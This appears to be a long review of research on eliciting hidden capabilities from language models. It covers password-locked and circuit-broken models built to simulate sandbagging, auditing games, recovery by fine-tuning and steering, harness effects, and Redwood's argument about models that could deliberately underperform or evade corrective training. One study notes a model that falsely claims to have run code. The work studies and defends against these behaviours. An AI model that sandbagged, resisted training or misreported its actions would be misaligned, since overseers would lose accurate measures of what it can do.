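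### Why the search failed on competition mathematics

Gao, Wang and colleagues reported in *p1* (April 2026) that prompt search worked on IFBench but not on AIME. GEPA raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's IFBench score from 35.0% to 39.1%, and a search based on reinforcement learning raised it to 39.5%. On AIME 2025, the model scored 47.0% before the search, 46.9% with GEPA's prompt and 47.2% with the prompt from the reinforcement-learning search. Agrawal and colleagues had found gains on AIME, but with different models and on a test of only 30 problems.

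Gao and colleagues explain the failure by separating two reasons why prompts get different scores. Some prompts really are better, and the same prompt also gets different scores from run to run. For N prompts tried M times each on one problem, the expected variance of the measured scores is:

**(N − 1)/N² · Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − p̄)²**

Here pₙ is the true success rate of prompt n, and p̄ is the average of these rates. The left-hand term is noise, which shrinks with more attempts, and the right-hand term measures the real difference between prompts. If two prompts have true success rates of 50% and 60% and the program tries each once, the left-hand term is 0.1225 and the right-hand term is 0.0025. The two terms become equal at 49 attempts per prompt.

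Adding problems reduces the noise too, but on AIME it also reduces the real difference between prompts, because a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt on another. On IFBench, a prompt that helps with one question tends to help with the rest, so the search can separate good prompts from bad ones.

This explains why the search failed, but a better prompt did exist. Gao and colleagues found it by searching again with only two AIME 2024 problems, chosen because their scores depended strongly on the prompt. The new prompt raised the AIME 2025 score from 47.0% to 54.0% and the AIME 2026 score from 54.4% to 62.2%, and it also helped a larger Qwen3 model. But the method isn't reliable, because other selections of one to four problems changed the AIME 2025 score by between −2 and +3 points, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained at most 1.4 points.

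The winning prompt told the model to think aloud without editing, and to include doubts, dead ends and alternative approaches. It is in effect a longer version of "Let's think step by step". The model was a version of Qwen3 without a separate reasoning mode, and its training had evidently not eliminated the benefit of this kind of prompt.

### Which kinds of prompting still help

General-purpose prompt phrases have lost much of their value on short problems with checkable answers. Politeness made almost no overall difference even to GPT-4o, and asking a model to reason step by step adds only a few points when it already does so. But models are still sensitive to prompts. A Nature Asia press release on DeepSeek-R1, one of the first widely used models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, lists this sensitivity among the model's limitations and recommends careful prompt design.

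Giving a model context, goals and criteria for success still helps, because a model can't learn from training which documents an earlier search found or what a particular customer will accept. The gains on HotpotQA and IFBench fit this explanation. So does Anthropic's cut to Claude Code's system prompt, which removed general precautions and left users' own requirements in place. But the task often can't be done well without this information, so a model that does better with it hasn't necessarily revealed a hidden ability. The prompting that still helps most is therefore weak evidence that developers have overlooked abilities in their models.

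Too little has been measured to judge whether training has made prompting technique matter less for long, messy work with tools. The controlled experiments here mostly use small or older models on questions that take minutes, and the only commercial model from 2026 is Qwen4-Max. A comparable test for agents would have to repeat hours-long tasks many times with each prompt, because the calculation by Gao and colleagues suggests that a handful of runs would be too few to detect even a ten-point difference.

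## Experiments on models with deliberately hidden abilities

A failed search for a better prompt is hard to judge, because nobody knows the best score an ordinary model could reach. Some researchers avoid this problem by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. They know how well the model performs when the ability is available, so they can measure how much of that performance a method recovers for someone who doesn't know the secret.

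### Making a password-locked model

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard way to hide a model's abilities. They fine-tuned a capable model to give good answers to questions that came with a password and to copy a much weaker model's answers to questions that didn't. The resulting password-locked model answers well when the password is in the prompt, and otherwise imitates the weak model, including its mistakes. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write code like the 1-billion-parameter Pythia-1B unless the prompt contained the password.

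The password contains no information about programming, so the difference between the model's scores with and without it measures the hidden ability. Researchers then try to recover the ability without using the password:

**Share recovered = (score after the attempt − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)**

If a model scores 20% without the password, 80% with it, and 65% after an attempt to recover the hidden ability without the password, the attempt has recovered three-quarters of that ability.

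### How few demonstrations it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a worked solution gives the model much more information than a single-letter answer.

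Training a locked model on one kind of problem often unlocked its ability on other kinds, even when the researchers had used a different password for each kind. But demonstrations from a subject that had not been locked did little. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but left them well short of their full ability, however many the researchers used. This limit would be a serious problem when a model is better at a task than anyone who could write demonstrations for it.

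Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems in each round, and the researchers trained it on the 64 best attempts. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, but worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there was rarely a correct solution to reward. A model that solves 10% of problems produces about 64 correct answers per round, while one that solves 0.1% has about an even chance of producing none, leaving only wrong answers to train on. Reinforcement learning recovered none of the ability of a model that had been trained to output random tokens when the password was missing.

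Combining the two methods can help. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned locked models on a weaker model's demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning. This recovered 88–99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. The fine-tuning got the models to attempt correct answers, which the reinforcement learning could then reward. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the models to exploit flaws in the scoring, according to a summary from MATS, a research training programme.

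### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game*, published by Hofstätter and colleagues in 2025, compared several methods on password-locked models and on a harder kind that it introduced. The harder models have also had "circuit-breaking", which trains a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to differ when the password is absent. The methods included:

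- **Few-shot prompting**, which puts correctly answered questions in the prompt.
- **Prefilling**, which writes the start of the model's answer, for example a phrase that commits it to answering correctly.
- **Activation steering**, which changes the activations directly, usually by adding a fixed pattern to them.
- **Fine-tuning** on correct answers.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning brought out the ability in the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

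Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, retested the multiple-choice models, which are versions of Mistral, and measured their accuracy without the password:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
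| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. A tester who tried only the five examples on the circuit-broken base model would have concluded that it knew almost nothing, although prefilling more than doubled its score. Giving five examples also had opposite effects on two ordinary models that Niyigaba and colleagues instructed to underperform on MMLU. It raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%.

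Fine-tuning did worse than either kind of prompt on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict the recommendation in *The Elicitation Game*. The number of demonstrations may explain this. Elsewhere in their paper, Niyigaba and colleagues train on 4 to 16 demonstrations, far fewer than the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions.

Steering also looks more effective than it did in earlier work. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered 94–101% of the hidden multiple-choice performance in eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters, and 99% and 94% in the two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. They found a direction along which the locked and unlocked states differ, and set the model's position along it to the unlocked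 value instead of adding a pattern to the activations. In a small Qwen model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low for much of the way between them, then rose steeply at around +31. Moving the model only as far as 0 recovered about a third of the hidden performance on average, so a steering method can fail simply because it doesn't move the model far enough.

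Le and colleagues needed to see the model unlocked to find that value, and they generally used the password to unlock it. In one test without the password, they recovered only about 28%. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) avoid this problem in *Activation Flow* by calculating the change in activations from the correct answers to 40 questions. Their method raised the average accuracy of six locked models on easy science questions from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning and 92% for the unlocked models. In one of the Qwen models, the change consisted of 3,584 numbers, whereas fine-tuning adjusted about 10 million.

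The steering method of Le and colleagues still fails against circuit-breaking. On the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, it appeared to recover 89% of the hidden performance when they looked only at which letter the model chose. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the method actually recovered 35%. Multiple-choice scores can therefore make an elicitation method look much better than it is.

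### A test in which the testers did not know the answer

Researchers who know where an ability is hidden may unconsciously choose methods that suit it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models and another work out which of them were hiding abilities. The two locked models, Cedar and Oak, simulated sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Cedar imitated a weaker Llama model on many tasks. Oak underperformed only on computer-hacking challenges, and its password was two-space indentation in the description of its tools. It did well with that indentation and badly with the usual four spaces.

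After 160 person-hours without training the models, the testers had classified only one of the five correctly. They relied heavily on prompting, trying worked examples and sixteen system prompts, some of which contained Bible verses or instructions to do badly. Several of these prompts raised ordinary models' scores at least as much as Cedar's, so the testers could not reliably recognise a locked model.

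Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration then raised Cedar's scores above those it reached with its password. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration of a hacking challenge also raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 points, compared with only 13 points from its password. Demonstrations of other tasks hardly helped. A model can therefore score higher than it does with its password, and a method can recover 100% of what researchers hid but still miss other abilities.

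### Adjusting attention heads and a fraction of the parameters

Niyigaba and colleagues also developed a method that acts on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They looked for heads whose activity was less connected to that of related heads when the model was underperforming than when it was trying to answer correctly. Switching these off in Mistral-24B, which they had told to underperform, raised its MMLU score from 24% to 53%. Training small adjustments to the same heads on four correct demonstrations raised it to 71%, compared with 68% for fine-tuning the whole model. When the four models they tested were trying to answer correctly, switching off the heads lowered their scores by at most 1.25 points.

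The method also works without the password. The researchers approximated the unlocked state with prefilled answers, and the method then scored 52% on both password-locked Mistral models, compared with 28% and 18% for full fine-tuning. But prefilling alone had already scored 57% and 50%, so the method gained little or nothing over a simple prompt on these models.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for hidden tendencies instead of abilities. They fine-tune a model on examples of an unwanted behaviour, training only 3–25% of the parameters in a small adapter attached to the model. A model that already has the tendency picks up the behaviour sooner than one that doesn't. The method distinguished models with planted behaviours from similar models without them, which ten prompting attacks had failed to do.

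The method also worked on a tendency that nobody had planted. Another team had discovered, through a large search for prompts, that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes outputs false claims that it has run code. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adapter's parameters, the model showed this behaviour at 64% of the level produced by training the whole adapter. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the prompt search had not found.

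The experiments took about 541 hours of GPU time in total, and each run on the smallest models took between 14 and 89 minutes. A tester has to suspect a particular behaviour and supply examples of it, so the method can't find one that nobody has thought of. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method gives false alarms.

### From planted locks to undiscovered abilities

The main objection to these experiments is that a planted lock is unusually easy to undo. Training creates a single switch between two complete ways of answering, and the steep rise in accuracy that Le and colleagues found looks very much like one. An ability that nobody has prompted yet may have no such switch. It may be spread across several weak skills, be only partly learned, or depend on a long procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 because its harness discarded its reasoning, and changing the model's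 activations would not have brought that reasoning back. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their locks don't test what a model could do with better tools. They add that the hidden skill may have been easier to bring out than a natural one because they had specifically trained it.

Some evidence supports the objection. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for experiments, none of them password-locked. The training had changed the models' activations even on unrelated text. An AI agent that could see these changes was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, a post on LessWrong, reports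 that it was difficult to train locks that survive even weak attempts to remove them.

Locks made in other ways are somewhat harder to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to underperform whenever a prompt suggested a test, and still recovered 95–101% of the hidden performance. But when the training spread the underperformance across a longer written answer, the recovery method failed in three of four usable runs. A direction found in a model instructed to underperform also recovered almost none of the hidden performance in a password-locked one. Since the direction didn't transfer between two artificial locks, there is little reason to expect it to work on an ability hidden in some other way.

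The figures for how little it takes to recover an ability, such as one demonstration or 3,584 numbers, therefore probably don't apply to undiscovered abilities in ordinary models. The ranking of methods is no more reliable, since it changes even between locked models. Passing these tests is better seen as a minimum requirement for a method. If a method can't unlock a standard password-locked model, its failure to find anything in a commercial model is weak evidence that the commercial model has no undiscovered abilities.

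Two conclusions still hold. The example of Cedar is enough to show that a long and varied search for prompts can miss a large ability. Reinforcement learning also needs occasional successes to reward. This is probably a greater problem with natural abilities, because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained even their weak models to attempt the tasks.

The ordinary models that Taylor and colleagues used as decoys provide more direct evidence about undiscovered abilities, since nobody had hidden anything in them. Showing one of these models a single worked solution raised its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by 10 points. One solution can't teach much science, so the model probably had some of this ability already. One demonstration also brought most models close to 100% at tic-tac-toe, but the opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could win by copying the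 moves it had seen.

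## How to tell an undiscovered technique from a real limit

An ordinary model has no password that reveals what it can do, so testers need other evidence to work out why it failed a task. Suppose a tester asks a model to fix a bug in a program 200 times, checks each attempt automatically and finds that all 200 fail. The model may be unable to fix the bug, or the tester may be using the wrong prompt. Three other explanations are possible, and each predicts a different result when the tester changes the set-up.

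### Five explanations for a failure

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| No ability | Failures continue with varied prompts, good harnesses and large budgets, and fine-tuning on a few similar bugs doesn't help |
| Poor prompt | A different prompt succeeds without giving away anything about the bug |
| Poor harness or too small a budget | Attempts break off or lose earlier work, and a better harness or more tokens helps with the same prompt |
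| Faulty test | A fix known to be correct fails too |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | The model does worse than on equally hard tasks where it has no reason to hide its ability, and a few demonstrations may suddenly restore its performance |

More than one of these can be true at once. Testers shouldıcheck for a faulty test first, because the check takes little work and a faulty test makes the other evidence worthless. Human reviewers had already screened the 500 real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, but *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) excluded eight of them because the official fix failed in the test environment. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports using only the 484 tasks that work on Epoch's systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to compare a few results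 with the developer's published scores, in case the hosting company is running a degraded copy of the model. It also advises them to read the records of failed attempts, which may reveal a misread instruction, a formatting error or a subtle refusal.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), shows how much a poor harness can matter. CAIS tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on difficult programming tasks, using Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line, and OpenAI's own Codex.

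| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

With the Terminus-2 harness, the smallest model scored 13 points below the largest, but with Codex the difference was less than 3 points. A tester who used only Terminus-2 would have blamed the small model for a weakness that came mostly from the harness.

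Sandbagging is harder to detect, because a model that fails whenever it recognises a test looks like a model without the ability. Redwood Research points out that if such a model underperformed on only a few tasks, its scores there would look suspiciously low beside its other results, and if it underperformed on many, its developers would notice the weakness and train it away. But this argument depends on testers knowing roughly what score to expect. Nobody has a good idea how well a model should be able to manipulate its own internal states, for example, so a low score on that task would not look suspicious.

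The most direct way to separate the explanations is to change one thing at a time. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) did this with AI agents that had to make neuroscience datasets usable for new analyses. Newer models raised the scores, and so did a prompt the researchers revised after seeing how the agents failed. A different harness made no significant difference to Claude Opus's score but lowered the GPT model's. The original prompt was therefore part of the problem, although some of the new prompt's gain may come from information the researchers added in response to the failures.

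### What 200 failures prove

If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is:

**Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

If all 200 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1.5%, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of 200 failures in a row. The bound applies only to the prompt, harness and budget tested, and it assumes that the attempts are independent. If the tester uses a setting that nearly always picks the most probable next token, 200 attempts may be little more than one attempt repeated.

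If 200 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 0.5%. At that rate, 200 attempts would all fail about 37% of the time, and it would take about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Such a low rate can matter, since a model that makes 10,000 attempts would succeed about 50 times.

Suppose the tester then writes a second prompt, which tells the model to reproduce the bug before changing any code, and gets 12 successes in 200 attempts. If the two prompts were equally good, the chance that all 12 successes would come from the new one is about 1 in 5,000. The model can therefore fix the bug, and the old prompt was at least part of the reason it failed before. The 1.5% bound still holds for the old prompt, but it never applied to the model's capability. If the new prompt had also named the faulty file, the tester would know only that the model can fix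 the bug when told which file it is in.

If the second prompt fails too, that is stronger evidence of a real limit the more the prompt differed from the first. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and that if it does, any sensible prompt has a 10% chance of bringing it out. After 20 unrelated prompts have failed, with enough attempts at each, the probability that the model has the ability falls to 11%. If the 20 prompts are rewordings of one idea, they may count as little more than a single prompt, which would lower the probability only to 47%. Testers rarely know where their prompts fall between these extremes. For a password-locked model, even a large and varied set of prompts may not include one that works.

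### Larger budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how far larger budgets raise scores. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026, let them submit answers repeatedly, and summarised old material when the conversation got long. The gains below are averages across the models:

| Test | Usual budget per attempt (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
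|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

If a score is still rising when the token budget runs out, the test hasn't reached the model's limit. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, by the study's criterion of gaining at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

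A score that has stopped rising is harder to interpret, because it may not reflect a real limit. On HealthBench, longer attempts added almost nothing to the score, but the models could produce better answers than they usually gave. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted a success if any of them passed, the pass rate rose from 50% to 78%. Someone using the models would still have to pick out the good answer.

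The records also show why extra tokens helped so little. When the models received no feedback, at least 92% of the attempts on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and few ended because it ran out of tokens. More tokens can't help a model that has stopped trying new ideas, but a prompt that gets it to try a different approach might.

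Feedback complicates the comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the tester told the models whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Some of the larger gain therefore comes from the tester's information. Counting that gain is fair if the eventual user can also check answers, as programmers often can, but it overstates what other users could get.

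### When independent teams reach the same score

If several teams work separately on a model and all reach about the same score, a large undiscovered gain becomes less likely. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists three results for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 52.8% with a minimal harness, 63.2% with a fuller one called SWE-agent, and 63.7% with Anthropic's own. The last two scores nearly match, but a tester with only the minimal harness would have underestimated the model by about 11 points.

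METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither product seemed to beat METR's default harnesses on this measure, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into these products, so this is good evidence that METR wasn't missing an easy gain. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning its own harnesses for two of its models, and that it still treats its results as lower bounds.

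Similar averages can hide large differences on hard tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses each on 642 programming tasks. Two of the models scored above 95%, so the choice of harness could make little difference to their scores. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for one and 1.7 for the other. For the third model, Inkling, the gap was 7.5 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with one harness and 32 with another.

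Harnesses with similar scores can also use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points across three harnesses, and most of the differences could have been chance, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token budget, the least efficient harness would have made the model look much less capable.

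The main weakness of this kind of evidence is that the teams read the same papers and borrow the same ideas, so they can all miss the same technique. In 2020, for example, many teams could have asked GPT-3 for immediate answers to arithmetic problems and agreed on a limit on its accuracy far below what it could reach by working step by step.

### Fine-tuning and internal states

In the example of the bug, the tester could fine-tune the model on correct fixes for 50 other bugs of the same kind and then try the original bug again with the original prompt. If the model now succeeds in 80 of 200 attempts, it probably already had most of the ability, because 50 examples are unlikely to teach a difficult programming skill from nothing. That would make the explanation "no ability" much weaker. But the tester still wouldn't know whether any prompt could achieve the same result, because fine-tuning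 can change a model in ways that a prompt can't.

If the model still fails 200 times after training, that is stronger evidence of a limit than another failed prompt. But the training may have used too few examples, or taught a method that suits people better than the model. If the model succeeds only after thousands of examples, the training probably taught it the ability. The original bug must also differ from the training bugs in more than variable names, or the model could succeed by copying a fix.

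A model's internal states may also contain information that its answers don't express. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the model's activations. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) used probes on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The task was to sort users' requests into eight classes using three yes-or-no questions: whether the request would need outside information, whether it would need some calculation or comparison, and whether it would need an action that changes something, such as booking a flight.

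The probes got all three answers right for 92.5–94.8% of 920 new requests. The same models did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests in words, with four examples in the prompt. The probes also seem to have handled misleading phrases well, beating the best text-only classifier by about 20 to 24 points on requests written to suggest a wrong answer.

This doesn't prove that a better prompt would close the gap. The probes could learn the researchers' definitions from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt contained only four. One of these definitions is rather arbitrary, since it counts "find a hotel" as requiring no action even if the user obviously wants to book a room. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. A successful probe is therefore a good reason to keep looking for a technique, but weaker evidence of an ability than a correct answer is.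 If a probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The UK government's AI Security Institute has turned much of this reasoning into a checklist for its own researchers. They start by establishing a baseline, so that they measure any gain against a reasonable score. Before the full experiment, they also decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a small pilot. They must keep the data for developing a technique separate from the data for the final test.

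The rest of the checklist is about getting the most out of the model. Researchers look for and fix glaring failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help, including step-by-step reasoning. They report failed techniques as well as successful ones. The institute says this is to avoid duplicated work, but the failures are also essential to any claim about a limit, because they show how wide a range of techniques the researchers tried.

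The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and it treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as evolving norms, which a working group keeps under review. Following the protocol makes a failure much more informative. But researchers can try only the techniques they know about, and they can't use the protocol to work out how much an unknown one would add.

The International Network's 2026 guide builds on this protocol and suggests dividing the test questions into three sets. Testers read two to five questions closely to see how the model behaves, use 70–80% to improve the prompt and settings, and keep 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, that might mean 5, 145 and 50. A final score from only 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way if the model gets half of them right. The guide therefore treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and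 says that the absolute number of questions matters more.

### When a test score can serve as an upper bound

Redwood Research asks what a developer must show before treating a model's elicited score as an upper bound on its ability. It separates the risk that people will get more out of the model than the testers did from the risk that the model itself will perform better in use than in the test.

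When the risk comes from people, the testers have to be at least as capable as the users they stand in for. Redwood thinks a team of 100 full-time contractors could plausibly stand in for the terrorists likely to act alone. But no team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community over the coming years. The bound therefore holds only until techniques improve, and the developer then has to repeat the tests. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, but the developer can't withdraw published parameters when somebody finds a better technique.

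This is a significant concession to the claim that developers don't know their models' limits. Redwood doesn't try to bound what people might eventually discover. The rest of its argument is about the model's own behaviour, and has one version for prompting and another for fine-tuning.

The version for prompting uses a "helpful-only" model, which developers have trained to follow every request without refusing. It has three premises:

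1. **The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform.** The list could be incomplete. One less obvious entry is imitation: a model asked to fool a detector might write what a person would write instead of working out what would fool it.
2. **Helpful-only training removes most of them.** This is plausible for a general reluctance to do harm, which would also show up during that training. It can fail for a behaviour that appears only in a few important tests.
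3. **Those that remain are unlikely.** The main one is sandbagging. A developer can argue that the model can't work out a strategy for it, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones, as expected.

The argument that a model can't plan to sandbag gets weaker as models improve. Redwood thought models at the time were barely capable of the necessary reasoning, and noted that nobody had investigated this rigorously.

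If sandbagging is a realistic possibility, the developer needs the fine-tuning version. One of its assumptions is that a model that underperforms on the test would also underperform during training, where the developer can correct it. Suppose the developer trains on five of ten dangerous tasks, and the model sandbags only when asked to collude with other models. If collusion is among the other five tasks, training won't correct the sandbagging. A model might also detect that a person wrote the demonstrations, imitate them faithfully in training, and underperform again when it writes its own answers. Redwood suggests mixing human and model text irregularly so that the model can't distinguish which it is continuing.

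The training also has to penalise underperformance. It won't if human graders can't tell a mediocre answer from the model's best, or if the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the humans, so training them to work like people might have made them worse.

Finally, the training has to remove the behaviour it penalises. A few expensive demonstrations may not be enough, and training only slightly penalises a model that rarely sandbags. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid trying its best strategies, so that the training never rewards them. Redwood thinks people could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try. It also considers the more speculative possibility that a very capable model could interfere with the training.

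Developers can check parts of this argument by hiding abilities in models and trying to recover them. Redwood considers diverse experiments of this kind useful evidence, but they can't include an ability that nobody has ever brought out, because experimenters can only hide abilities they have already seen.

### Testing old models with new techniques

The most direct test of the claim that developers miss large gains is to apply recently discovered techniques to a model from a year or more ago, with its parameters unchanged. The result should be compared with the best score that the techniques of the model's time could achieve. Old and new techniques should have the same budget, and the questions should be new, because people may have tuned the later techniques on familiar tests. If the score rises a lot, people were missing a large gain when the model came out. If it barely changes, the strong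 version of the claim looks doubtful for those tasks, although a better technique may still turn up. The best-known positive result is the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores with step-by-step prompting.

METR (2024) ran an early version of the test on GPT-4, using about 195 tasks in programming, research and question answering. OpenAI's training after text prediction had raised the model's success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then kept the June 2023 version fixed and added about a year of improvements to its harness, including better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, a gain that could have been chance. Two popular outside harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. METR took this as tentative evidence that dramatic gains are hard to find once a developer has trained a model competently, but it still expected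 substantial room for improvement. It had tried only some of the known techniques and did not have full access to the model.

In the most controlled recent test, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran one open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a harness designed for Qwen models. The model attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each release. Its average success rate was 30.5%, with no significant trend over time. One of the earliest releases had the highest score, 39%, and a later one had the lowest, 23%. Meanwhile, tokens per task rose by over 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest.

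Much of the variation between releases was probably noise. The two runs disagreed on about 12% of the tasks, enough to produce a range of around 10 points among 35 equally good releases. The experiment also stopped every attempt after ten minutes, and this may have held back the later releases, which took more turns. More importantly, many of the changes to Qwen Code, such as support for more languages, had nothing to do with fixing bugs. The result shows that months of ordinary product development added little to this model's performance, but it doesn't test the best techniques discovered in that time.

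Two of the experiments on harnesses and budgets are also partial tests. METR tried GPT-5 with a newer version of Codex six months after the model's release and found no improvement over METR's own harness. McFadyen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, the same large budgets and summaries as models from early 2026. The newer models still solved a larger share of the tasks on every test, and the two oldest models stopped improving sooner on FrontierMath. Simple general techniques therefore didn't bring 2025's models up to the level of their successors. But the researchers didn't try to get the best possible performance from each model, so a harness built for Opus 4 might have narrowed the difference.

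*HarnessX* (2026) describes an automatic system that adapts the harness to each model by repeatedly revising it after failures. On 55 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 rose from 45% to a peak of 64%, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B made no lasting gain. The paper interprets the small model's result as a capability floor, below which a model can't use the improvements. The 64% is the best of several rounds on a small set, so it probably includes some luck. GPT-5.4's starting score also looks low, since the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 63.7% on the full test. Unless these 55 tasks were unusually hard, much of the gain may have come from fixing a weak initial harness.

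A new harness can also do part of the task itself. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4 mini, whose parameters stayed fixed, and the best of these harnesses raised its accuracy considerably. The most effective techniques built the structure of the test questions into the harness, in some cases using ordinary code to work out the answer from facts the model had extracted. Such gains come partly from the harness and the stronger model that wrote it, so counting them entirely as hidden ability in GPT-5.4 mini would be misleading.

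None of these studies combines an old model, the best later techniques, equal budgets and new questions. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes that a model with fixed parameters has a performance ceiling that no harness can raise. It says the decisive test would keep the parameters fixed and vary the harness, and acknowledges that its own data don't provide such a test. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models across a range of harnesses and found that, for some tasks, switching harnesses made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. But they had too few results from different dates to tell whether harnesses had improved over time or how much more they could improve.

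## How users form prompting habits in ordinary use

Researchers who test a model can try hundreds of prompts and score every answer. Everyday chatbot users usually write one prompt, read the answer, and accept it or ask for changes. The answers they get therefore depend heavily on their prompting habits.

A prompting habit is a way of asking that a person repeats across tasks, whether or not it works well. Someone who opens every request with "Hi, can you help me" has a habit. Prompting skill is the ability to get better results than other people from the same model on the same task. To find out whether the greeting is also part of a skill, we would have to compare that person's results with those of people who ask differently. Chat logs contain much evidence about habits, but usually little about whether the answers were good.

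### Separating the wording from the task

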